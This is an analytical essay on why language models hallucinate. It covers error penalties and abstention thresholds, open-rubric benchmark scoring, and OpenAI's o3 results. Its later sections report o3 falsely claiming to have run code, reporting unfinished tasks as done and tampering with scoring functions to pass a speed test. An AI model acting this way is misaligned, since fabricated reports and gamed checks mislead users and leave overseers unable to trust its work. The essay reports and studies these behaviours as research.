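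Suppose the imaginary model is overconfident about its second group, assigning 80% confidence to all 200 questions but getting only 60% of them right. With L = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so it answers them. If its confidence were accurate, it would gain 160 − 3 × 40 = 40 points. Instead it gets 120 right and 80 wrong, and loses 120 points. Actual frontier models make the same kind of mistake. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 and 9 in the SimpleQA questions, all four models they tested scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

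If the overconfidence is consistent, a developer can test the model on questions with known answers and set the cutoff at the stated confidence where it is right 75% of the time, which may be 90%. One cutoff may not suit every topic, since a model could be overconfident about case law and well calibrated about geography. The 2000 paper's remedy was a separate threshold for each class of data, and a developer could likewise set separate cutoffs for law and geography. None of this helps if the confidence scores, like those of Model A earlier, don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

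### Choosing the penalty

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, doesn't set L. Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and colleagues describe the December 2025 version as giving only a vague ranking, in which a right answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, and so does any threshold between 0 and 1. The ranking doesn't settle which of the two small OpenAI models did better on the bare SimpleQA questions, because L = 0.05 fits it and o4-mini still scores higher than GPT-5-mini at that penalty.

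One possible default is L = 1, which Artificial Analysis uses. Kalai and colleagues consider it arguably better than the usual threshold of zero but not right for every question. They point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. The direction of an error can also matter, because overstating the capacity is worse than understating it, and a single L can't account for that. Users don't usually say how sure they want the model to be, so the model has to infer the stakes from the question, or the developer has to set them for a particular product.

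One way to estimate L is to compare each outcome with what the user would have done after an "I don't know". If the user would have looked the fact up in five minutes, a right answer saves five minutes. If an unnoticed wrong answer leaves them two hours worse off than looking it up would have, L is 120/5 = 24 and the threshold is 96%.

Now suppose the user can check any answer in one minute, and the check always catches an error. A right answer saves four minutes and a wrong one wastes one, so L is 1/4 and the threshold is only 20%. Some guesses that would be too risky in the first case are now worth giving. But if the check catches only half of the errors, a wrong answer wastes about an hour on average, so L is about 15 and the threshold rises to 94%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how many errors the user misses.

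There is some evidence that a confident wrong answer often replaces the user's own doubt, which might otherwise have led them to check. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave participants questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether they had asked for the advice or it simply appeared. They answered more questions than people without AI but were right about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors made participants rely on the advice less and admit ignorance more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Since the advice was wrong by design, the experiment can't show how often chatbots mislead people.

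Long replies are even harder to check. In *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, a French-language article on OpenAI's work on hallucination, Storchan argues that human checking doesn't scale as people give AI systems longer tasks, because each reply contains more separate claims that each need checking. The one-minute check in the example is plausible for a date or a name, but not for a twenty-page report.

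The wording of a question doesn't always show what is at stake. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a project in which the British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated repeated answers to 22 of these questions by hand, on subjects including voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated rules or figures as current, and several applied rules from one part of the UK to the whole country. Questions like these look routine, but someone can lose an entitlement because of a wrong answer, so L should be high. Even a high threshold may not be enough, because a model can be very sure of a rule that has since changed.

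### The case that abstaining costs too much

Raising the threshold leaves more questions unanswered. Wei Xing argued in September 2025 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, that people would stop using a chatbot that often said it didn't know. Xing also argued that estimating how sure a model is would increase the computation needed for each reply.

Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for IBM's Granite language models, made the milder point that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful either, according to IBM Think, the company's online magazine. In the example, a model would do that only if the penalty were above 19. Soule asked for better evaluations and reward functions to decide where a model should sit between always answering and never answering, which amounts to asking for a sensible L. Her colleagues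 Chris Hay and Ayhan Sebin blamed training and tests that reward guessing. None of the three quantified the harm of abstaining.

The objection can go into the formula as a number. Suppose that each abstention costs a points because it annoys the user, instead of 0. Answering is then the better choice when

p > (L − a)/(1 + L)

With L = 3 and a = 1, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.5. In the example, the model would leave 300 questions unanswered instead of 500 and make 135 errors instead of 55. If a is as large as L, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer. Treating abstentions as that bad contradicts the Model Spec, which ranks no answer above a wrong one.

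The company and the user may also disagree about L. Users see an abstention straight away, but a user who never notices an error has no reason to leave because of it. If the behaviour Marcoccia and colleagues observed carries over to everyday use, a company that judged its chatbot by user retention would tend to set L too low for its users' good.

How often a chatbot would abstain also depends on what people ask. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the bare SimpleQA questions, but that test is a poor guide to everyday use. Storchan notes that SimpleQA Verified, a related test with 1,000 questions, targets the kind of fact that the theory predicts models will hallucinate. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on 900 out of 1,000 everyday questions and a 20% chance on the other 100. A threshold of 0.5 would leave 10% of the questions unanswered and cut errors from 125 to 45, but it would also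 lose 20 right answers. The real mix of questions could be better or worse, and will differ between products.

### How people react to "I don't know" and to hedged answers

*Learning from AVA* (2026) reports mixed reactions to abstention among users of AVA, an AI assistant for policy and development research. One said that "I don't know" was already half of the answer they were looking for, and another valued the honesty. A third objected, "I'm just going to go and use Google." That supports Xing's prediction, but the complaint was about a system that keeps saying it doesn't know. Another user wanted it to suggest where else to look, as a helpful person would. How much an abstention bothers users may therefore depend a good deal on what the assistant offers with it. These comments came from a few people doing policy research, who may not have acted as they said, and people who use a chatbot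 for fun may be less patient.

More experiments have looked at hedged answers, in which the model answers but admits doubt. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people's own answers more accurate. The hedges also lowered people's confidence in the model's answer and their willingness to act on it. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had no significant effect on those ratings. Participants judged the model equally honest and competent either way.

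Papers disagree about how expressing uncertainty affects trust. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites the same 2024 experiment, along with a later one, as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites other work and concludes that a hedged tone lowers trust, while a confident tone raises it even when the answer is wrong. Part of the disagreement may be about what "trust" means. A user can sensibly have less confidence in a doubtful answer, and may think better of the chatbot for warning them. A company that measured only trust in each answer would count the warning as a failure.

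*Why Bother Me Again?* also describes a group-chat experiment in which an AI agent posted messages on the user's behalf. People trusted the agent more when it asked for approval only for sensitive messages than when it asked before every message. An assistant that says "I don't know" only when the stakes are high might gain trust in the same way, but asking for approval is different from not answering.

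None of these results shows whether people would abandon a chatbot that abstains more. Interviews and short experiments record what people say or do in one setting, while Xing's prediction is about whether they come back next month. The best test would be for a company to give some users a version with a higher threshold and compare how many in each group were still using the chatbot some months later. Chatbot companies could do this, but no such comparison appears to be public. The comparison would also need to include users who leave after discovering that the chatbot gave them a wrong answer, since those losses count against a low threshold.

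### The computing cost

The cost of estimating confidence depends on the method. Kalai and colleagues tested one in which the model answers each question twice, then compares the answers and abstains if they are inconsistent, which takes three calls instead of one. They spent $2,778.56 on an experiment with four frontier models and 4,326 questions, run under five sets of instructions. If that total covers every run, it comes to roughly three cents per question in each run, including grading. Much of the cost came from the models' long reasoning.

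Three cents is little next to an hour of lost work, but it could be too much for a free chatbot that handles trivia all day. A service could therefore save the extra calls for questions where L is high. Methods that take a confidence score from the model's first answer need no extra calls, so Xing's point about cost applies mainly to methods that answer the same question several times. Even for those methods, it is weakest where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

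## Scoring tests so that guessing does not win

Most tests that developers use to compare models don't penalize wrong answers, so a model scores highest by answering every question. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucination persists even though many methods are known to reduce it.

Their argument starts with a short proof. Suppose a grader gives every reply either 1 or 0, always gives an abstention 0, and accepts at least one of the plausible replies to each question. It is uncertain which reply the grader will accept, but there are finitely many plausible ones, so at least one must have a nonzero chance of being accepted. That reply has an expected score above 0, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the replies. On a test of 1,000 birthdays it has never seen, a model that guesses will get about three right and 997 wrong, for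 an accuracy of 0.3%, while a model that always abstains will get 0%.

Developers use test scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms as well as finished models. Suppose two versions of a model answer the same 60 questions out of 100 correctly. On the remaining 40, the first version abstains, while the second guesses and gets four right. The second version scores 64 against 60, despite making 36 errors. A developer who chooses by accuracy will keep the version that guesses, and may make the same choice many times before release.

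A method that reduces hallucination through abstention also gives up some right answers, so accuracy falls. This can make the method look worse than what it replaces, and developers are less likely to adopt it.

According to Kalai and colleagues, adding a separate hallucination test would not remove the incentive to guess. They compare hallucination with the habit some chatbots had of opening replies with "Certainly". A single test can correct that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, whereas abstaining lowers scores on nearly all of them. In a post for OpenAI, they therefore ask for changes to the main scoreboards. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive either, because a guess still scores better on average than an abstention when the search finds nothing reliable.

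### Ten influential tests

To check how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on a single test of their own. Together, the four leaderboards use ten different tests.

| How the test scores a reply | Tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
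|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list of options | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Match with a known answer, sometimes from a list | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), BIG-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| A program checks the result | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| A language model grades on a 10-point scale | WildBench | Slight |

WildBench, which uses real conversations between people and chatbots, is the only one of these benchmarks that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it may still favour guessing. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some faults, which can include factual errors and hallucinations, scores 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer containing a falsehood.

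The review is small and reflects a single point in time. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, and HELM as a whole has hundreds of tests, some of which reward abstention. For example, a question in its Bias Benchmark for QA describes a Christian and a Muslim seen running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. But developers tend to advertise results on the ten tests in the table. Google reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI has also published results on all three.

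The review covers how tests score abstentions, not how the scoring affects models. Picking option C at random on a multiple-choice test is a guess, but it is quite different from inventing the title of someone's dissertation. IFEval is even less similar, since it checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing 300 words without a comma. The argument assumes that the habit of guessing carries over from tests like these to ordinary factual questions. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it.

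### Stating the score in the question

Exams have long penalised wrong answers to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues list several examples, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, the American Mathematics Competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE in the United States. Students knew the penalty before they started, but tests of language models that penalise errors have usually applied the penalty afterwards, without telling the model.

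The preprint proposes writing the scoring rule into each question, which it calls an open rubric. One version states the error penalty L. (For a 75% threshold the preprint prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Another version gives partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The two versions lead to the same decisions, because subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns 1, 0.75 and 0 into 1, 0 and −3, which is the scale with L = 3.

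Stating the rule also makes the ranking of models fairer. A model that isn't told the penalty for errors has to use one confidence threshold for every test, and will score badly when the tester's penalty calls for a different one. If the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every penalty, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. Testers don't have to agree on how much harm an error really does, because even an arbitrary penalty is fair once the model has been told what it is. They can also run the same questions under several penalties to see whether the model adjusts.

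The second half of the proposal is to put these rules into the tests that developers already report. On SWE-bench, for example, a model could decline to submit a software patch it expected to fail, and score higher than if it had submitted a broken one.

### An experiment with four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule changes how well a method for reducing hallucination appears to work. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The method is the consistency check from the previous section, in which the model answers each question twice, abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent, and otherwise gives its first answer.

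They first ran the questions with no scoring rule in the prompt. They report accuracy and the score at L = 1, which is right answers minus wrong ones, so subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the error rate. For example, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 49% and a score of 5, so it got 44% wrong. The table gives results per hundred questions. All figures except the right answers come from rounded scores and may be off by a point or so.

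| Model | Right, alone | Wrong, alone | Unanswered, alone | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Unanswered, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

With the check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right and 19 fewer wrong, Grok 4 gave 13 fewer right and 32 fewer wrong, and Opus 4.5 gave 3 fewer right and 10 fewer wrong. The check was fairly good at filtering out wrong answers. GPT-5 would have got about 7 (19%) of the 37 extra unanswered questions right, compared with 53% of all the questions it attempted without the check.

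The method lowered all four models' accuracy, but it is worth using even when the penalty for a wrong answer is quite small. The break-even penalty, which is the number of right answers lost divided by the number of errors avoided, is about 0.23 for GPT-5, 0.3 for Opus 4.5, 0.4 for Grok 4 and 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. If a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right one does good, the method is therefore worth using on the first three models. For Gemini 3 Pro, the case is close if the harm is exactly half.

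The researchers then repeated the experiment with the rule included in the question. At L = 0, the instruction was to make a best guess and never abstain. The next table gives each model's score per hundred questions, without and with the method.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Score at L = 1, rule unstated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
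| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The method lowers ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, but raises the score under the stated rules at each penalty in the other three. Developers would therefore adopt it if they used the stated rules, but reject it if they looked only at ordinary accuracy.

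Two details make this result less dramatic than it looks. The third column shows that at L = 1 an error penalty reverses the verdict even when the model doesn't know about it, so the reversal there doesn't depend on stating the rule. The accuracy gain in the second column comes from a different procedure. Abstaining has no benefit at L = 0, so the model instead compared its two answers and gave the one it judged better. The experiment shows that a system able to read the rule can abstain when the penalty for errors is high and use its second answer to guess better when there is none, so a developer doesn't have to sacrifice one score for the other. It doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

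Stating the rule is more clearly useful for comparing models, because a difference in how often they answer can look like a difference in knowledge. With no rule in the prompt, GPT-5's accuracy is 12 points higher than that of Opus 4.5, which leaves a third of the questions unanswered. When both are told to guess, the gap is 4 points.

At L = 1, stating the rule raised the unaided scores by 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for GPT-5, 20 for Grok 4 and 7 for Opus 4.5. All four unaided models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9. At L = 3, an answer was worth giving only if it had at least a 75% chance of being right, but even with this rule stated, the models got fewer than 75% of their attempts right. The consistency check improved the scores at these penalties too. Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one, so they responded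 to the rule, but too weakly.

These results come from one test of short factual questions and one simple method, with every model at its default settings. The researchers don't present them as a controlled comparison of the four models.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be applying the threshold, or it may only be reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate the two in small open-weight models. The main set was twelve checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. They answered trivia questions with the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording. In some runs Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain".

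The table gives the average share of questions on which the twelve checkpoints abstained.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

A model that followed the rule would abstain more from left to right across the last three columns, but these did not. Abstention depended heavily on the added line and hardly at all on the threshold. Without the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention slightly. Abstention at 93% had little room to rise further, but in four other models that abstained on 38–66% of questions with the line, the higher threshold raised abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

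Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model might decline a question when the threshold is 50% but answer it when the threshold is 90%, and no fixed estimate of its chance of being right can justify both choices. Without the added line, the checkpoints made such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst one did so on 40%. Moon notes that the stated threshold might itself change a model's confidence, or that some decisions might be random, so not every reversal is a failure to understand the rule.

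The models may simply not know how likely they are to be right, so Moon tested them with the probability supplied. The prompt contained the model's own earlier answer and a statement that it had, say, a 70% chance of being correct, followed by the rule and a choice between giving the answer and abstaining. At that probability, the model should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and withhold it if the threshold is 90%. The average score was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. The average rose to 0.18 when Moon posed the same problem in the abstract, with no question or answer attached, so the models could apply the rule a little but hardly ever applied it to their own answers.

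Small changes in wording mattered more than the threshold. At a 75% threshold, abstention was 24% when Moon expressed the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% for two paraphrases of it. A line that permitted "I don't know" without giving a threshold produced 55% abstention. This is a serious problem for a leaderboard, because two models could swap places over a phrase, and a model could score well at a high penalty just by abstaining on nearly everything.

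The added line also led to a lot of over-abstention, with the checkpoints answering only 7% of the questions at the 50% threshold. Moon compared this with a cutoff applied outside the model. The cutoff used the model's own estimate of the probability that an answer was true, corrected using questions with known answers, and withheld the answer if the corrected estimate fell below the threshold. With it, the checkpoints answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. The cutoff worked less well when Moon took the correction from one set of trivia questions and applied it to another.

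Moon also tried training OLMo 3 to follow the rule, using examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, an easier threshold it had not seen in training. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but over 90% when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. Training at four thresholds made the model answer steadily less as the threshold rose, but the same instruction still undid the abstention. In a smaller run on Qwen2.5-7B, training on two thresholds worked at 75%, so the failure may be specific to OLMo 3 or to the training recipe.

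It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier models. Moon is an independent researcher, the paper is a preprint, and the largest models in it have 32 billion parameters. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the stated threshold when Moon supplied the probability. The four frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more at higher thresholds, while Moon's released checkpoints did not when tested on similar questions. But earlier experiments that Moon reviews suggest larger models have a milder version of the same fault. In one, by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructions set the threshold at just 10%.

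The case for open rubrics still holds, because a model that ignores the threshold will lose points at some penalty, and a test should reveal that. But a test with one threshold and one wording isn't enough. Moon recommends publishing how a model's decisions change with the threshold and which questions it answers, along with its abstention rate.

### Users don't state penalties

Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use in this respect.

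They reply that a test could vary the penalty by question without stating it, which would measure whether a model can judge the stakes for itself. This would match everyday use better, but someone would have to decide how harmful each error is, which they admit is difficult. The rule could also go in the system message, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot before any user arrives. A hospital could then set a high threshold on its patients' behalf, provided that the model obeys it.

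Neither reply establishes how a model behaves when nobody has set a threshold. Grok 4 scored 22 at L = 1 when the question included the rule and 2 when it did not. A developer could train a model to do very well under open rubrics without changing its ordinary behaviour. Open rubrics are therefore a good test of whether a model can control its guessing, but a weaker test of whether it will do so for ordinary users. Testers can measure both by also asking the questions without any rule and applying a penalty afterwards.

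A related objection is that scoring answers as right, wrong or abstained leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess it was 1987". Kalai and colleagues call the three categories a false trichotomy, but they think them better than a choice between right and wrong with no place for "I don't know".

### Whether leaderboards are really to blame

The weakest part of the argument is the claim about developers. The proof shows that guessing raises accuracy, and the review shows that accuracy is the usual measure, but together they don't show that developers therefore build models that guess.

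The evidence for this is indirect. Companies advertise their results on these tests, and Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy is often the main number reported even for SimpleQA, whose creators intended otherwise. They cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025 that hallucination tests had struggled to gain wide adoption. Direct evidence would be something like a developer's record of dropping a hallucination-reducing method because accuracy fell, and Kalai and colleagues give no such case.

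Some of the paper's own figures weaken its argument. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly lower than o4-mini's. Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%, although their developers faced the same leaderboards. Leaderboards may encourage guessing, but some developers evidently build cautious models anyway.

Kalai and his co-authors seem to have softened their position. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, they claim that the problem "can only be addressed" by changing how the tests that dominate leaderboards are scored. They end their 2026 *Nature* article more modestly, suggesting that progress may depend "as much on what we measure as on what we build". Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which decides for itself which models to release. An explanation that puts much of the blame on public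 tests is convenient for the company, although this doesn't make it wrong.

Human preferences are another possible cause. Developers train models on people's ratings of replies, and if raters like a confident tone, training will produce confident models whatever the leaderboards measure. Moon's checkpoints provide some evidence for this. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy grew by about 9 percentage points on average during preference training, while accuracy hardly changed. But the models' scores under the stated 75% rule improved over the same stage in all four families, so greater overconfidence on multiple choice didn't mean worse decisions about when to answer. Kalai and colleagues also cite work in which training on human preferences reduced falsehoods such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

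Some published results now include error penalties. Kalai and colleagues mention the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which sets L = 1, as AA-Omniscience does. Their proposal would also put the rule in the prompt and apply penalties to established tests such as GPQA and SWE-bench.

Changing public tests may also leave in place a more direct cause of guessing, which is rewards that favor it in reinforcement learning. The proof applies to any grader that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including one that a developer uses to compute these rewards. A model trained this way gets more reward on average by guessing than by abstaining. The developer can change the reward without waiting for anyone else to revise a test.

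## Why OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than o1

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1, and a smaller model called o4-mini. OpenAI trained all three by reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. The system card for the two new models, a safety report published with their release, gives these results for two tests of factual knowledge (OpenAI, 2025).

| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
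|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 and also hallucinated at twice the rate. One would expect a pattern like this if reinforcement learning rewards guessing, but testing that explanation requires converting the rates into counts of right, wrong and unanswered questions.

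### What the two rates count

PersonQA is OpenAI's own set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. In a blog post, *21st April 2025*, Willison (2025) wrote that as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details. Outsiders therefore can't check how hard the questions are or how OpenAI grades the replies.

OpenAI describes accuracy as whether the model answered correctly, and the hallucination rate as how often it hallucinated, without giving a denominator. It also says both tests measure accuracy on attempted answers. The published figures can't both be shares of attempted answers, because each attempt would be either right or wrong and the two rates would add up to 100%, but for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 63%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* uses the same wording for an October 2025 update of GPT-5.

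Both rates are most likely shares of all questions, with the remainder left unanswered. There is good evidence of this for SimpleQA: the two rates for o4-mini in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) add up to 99%, and Kalai and colleagues' post for OpenAI lists the other 1% as abstentions. For PersonQA, the only evidence is that OpenAI uses the same two labels.

The other possible reading is that accuracy is a share of all questions and the hallucination rate is a share of attempted questions. Then o1 attempted 56% of PersonQA questions and got 84% of those right, while o3 attempted 88% and got 67% of those right. On either reading, o3 answered far more questions and got a larger share of its answers wrong. The rest of this section uses the first reading.

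The next table applies it to PersonQA and adds three models from the o3-mini system card, which OpenAI (2025) published that January. The last two columns are calculated.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (January) | 28.4% | 52.4% | 19.2% | 35% |
| o1-mini (January) | 19.6% | 27.4% | 53.0% | 42% |
| o3-mini (January) | 21.7% | 14.8% | 63.5% | 59% |
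| o1 (April) | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 (April) | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini (April) | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

(The first row may belong to the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The text of the January card names GPT-4o, but the heading in its table reads "GPT 4o-mini".)

### The 29 extra answers

Out of every 100 PersonQA questions, o1 left 37 unanswered and o3 left 8, so o3 gave 29 more answers, 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 attempted, it got about 41% of the additional questions right.

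That is an estimate, because o3 may have corrected some of o1's wrong answers. If it corrected three, for example, 9 of the 29 extra answers were right and 20 were wrong.

Accuracy when answering fell from about 75% for o1 to 64% for o3. o3's answers are therefore less trustworthy on average, but this doesn't show that o3 was worse than o1 at any particular question. If o1 had answered 29 more questions, starting with those it was surest of, its accuracy when answering would probably have fallen too, since it presumably abstained on the ones it found hardest. Judging whether o3 was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones would require confidence scores for both models, but OpenAI published only one operating point for each.

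Whether o3 was an improvement over o1 depends on the error penalty, L. With no penalty, o3 scores 59 and o1 scores 47. They tie at L = 12/17, or about 0.7, and at L = 1 o3 scores 26 and o1 scores 31. A user who could easily check the answers might reasonably prefer o3.

SimpleQA shows a much smaller difference, partly because o1 already attempted 91% of the questions and had little room to answer more. o3 attempted all of them, with 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones per hundred questions. Even these differences are uncertain. Four months later, the GPT-5 card gave o3 an accuracy of 54% and an error rate of 46%, instead of 49% and 51%. That 5-point change in accuracy is larger than the 2-point gap between o3 and o1. OpenAI explains that it tests the latest versions of its live models, so results may differ from those at launch.

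The version of the April card that Willison quoted had only the PersonQA results. OpenAI later added SimpleQA results and said the effect appeared minor there. Willison doubted that the PersonQA result was interesting enough to justify the dozens of headlines about it. He had a point, since one undocumented test is weak evidence for a general claim. But the 17-point rise in the error rate is too large to attribute to the kind of variation seen on SimpleQA.

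### OpenAI's explanation

According to the April card, o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces both more accurate and more inaccurate claims. OpenAI added that finding the cause would take more research.

This describes the higher answer rate but doesn't explain why o3 answered questions that o1 had declined. It also doesn't account for o3's lower accuracy when it answered. If o3 had only made more claims of the same quality, o1's 47% right and 16% wrong would have risen in proportion to about 69% right and 23% wrong at o3's answer rate. Instead, o3 got 59% right and 33% wrong.

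For o4-mini, the card instead gives the explanation that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. This is incomplete, because lack of knowledge limits how many questions a model can get right but doesn't prevent it from abstaining. o3-mini was also small and answered only 21.7% of PersonQA questions correctly, fewer than o4-mini. But it left 63.5% unanswered, so its error rate was 14.8%, slightly below that of o1, which knew much more.

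Between January and April 2025, the share of PersonQA questions that OpenAI's small reasoning models attempted rose from about 37% to 84%. By the same subtraction as before, about 30% of the extra answers were right. The large and small models changed in the same direction in the same release, which suggests that something in their shared training was the cause, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about that training to say what.

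### Training that pays only for right answers

The most popular candidate explanation is the reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at each problem, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a model tries a hard problem 100 times, abstaining in 40 attempts and guessing in 60, and six of the guesses are right. If only a right final answer earns a point, the average reward is 0.06. Abstentions earn 0 and guesses earn 0.1 on average, so training makes abstaining less likely and guessing more likely, even though 90% of the guesses were wrong. After many problems like this, the model will rarely abstain, whether or not it has become better at solving them.

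OpenAI gave a similar account in the GPT-5 card, saying that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. It was describing deception in general and didn't connect this account to the PersonQA result.

OpenAI also trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, yet it was the most cautious model in the table, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a model that guesses. The outcome must also depend on which problems the developer uses, how the reward treats an abstention, how long the reinforcement learning lasts and what other training the model gets. These may all have changed between o3-mini and o3.

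### Claims about actions that o3 never took

o3 also made false claims that are harder to blame on missing knowledge. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version of the model without a tool for running code. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that it often claimed to have run code anyway, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT, and defended the claim when the user questioned it. They found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 card that o3 would sometimes make false claims about its actions, report finishing tasks it hadn't finished, or invent past experiences.

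Chowdhury and colleagues suggested several causes. One is that rewarding correct final answers gives a model no reason to admit that it can't do something. Another is that OpenAI's reasoning models can't see their chains of thought from earlier turns of a conversation, so when a user asks how the model got a result, it may make up a plausible account. The second cause can't explain the PersonQA errors if each question starts a new conversation, as seems likely. The first could explain both those errors and the made-up accounts.

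There is also evidence that o3 had learned to pursue scores at the expense of the task. According to the April card, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts. In one task to make a computation run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the functions that measured the time. This is consistent with heavy training on rewards, but it is indirect evidence about why o3 would guess at a fact about a person.

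### Controlled experiments on small models

OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the same model before and after the reinforcement learning, so the best evidence comes from small open models. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four of them, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem ended with a line telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. All the problems had answers, so replying "I don't know" never earned a reward.

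They then gave the models unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a necessary number removed. Refusal rates fell in all four models on all three sets of such questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused at most 1% of that set after training. All four were already poor at this before training, with average refusal rates between 0 and about 20%.

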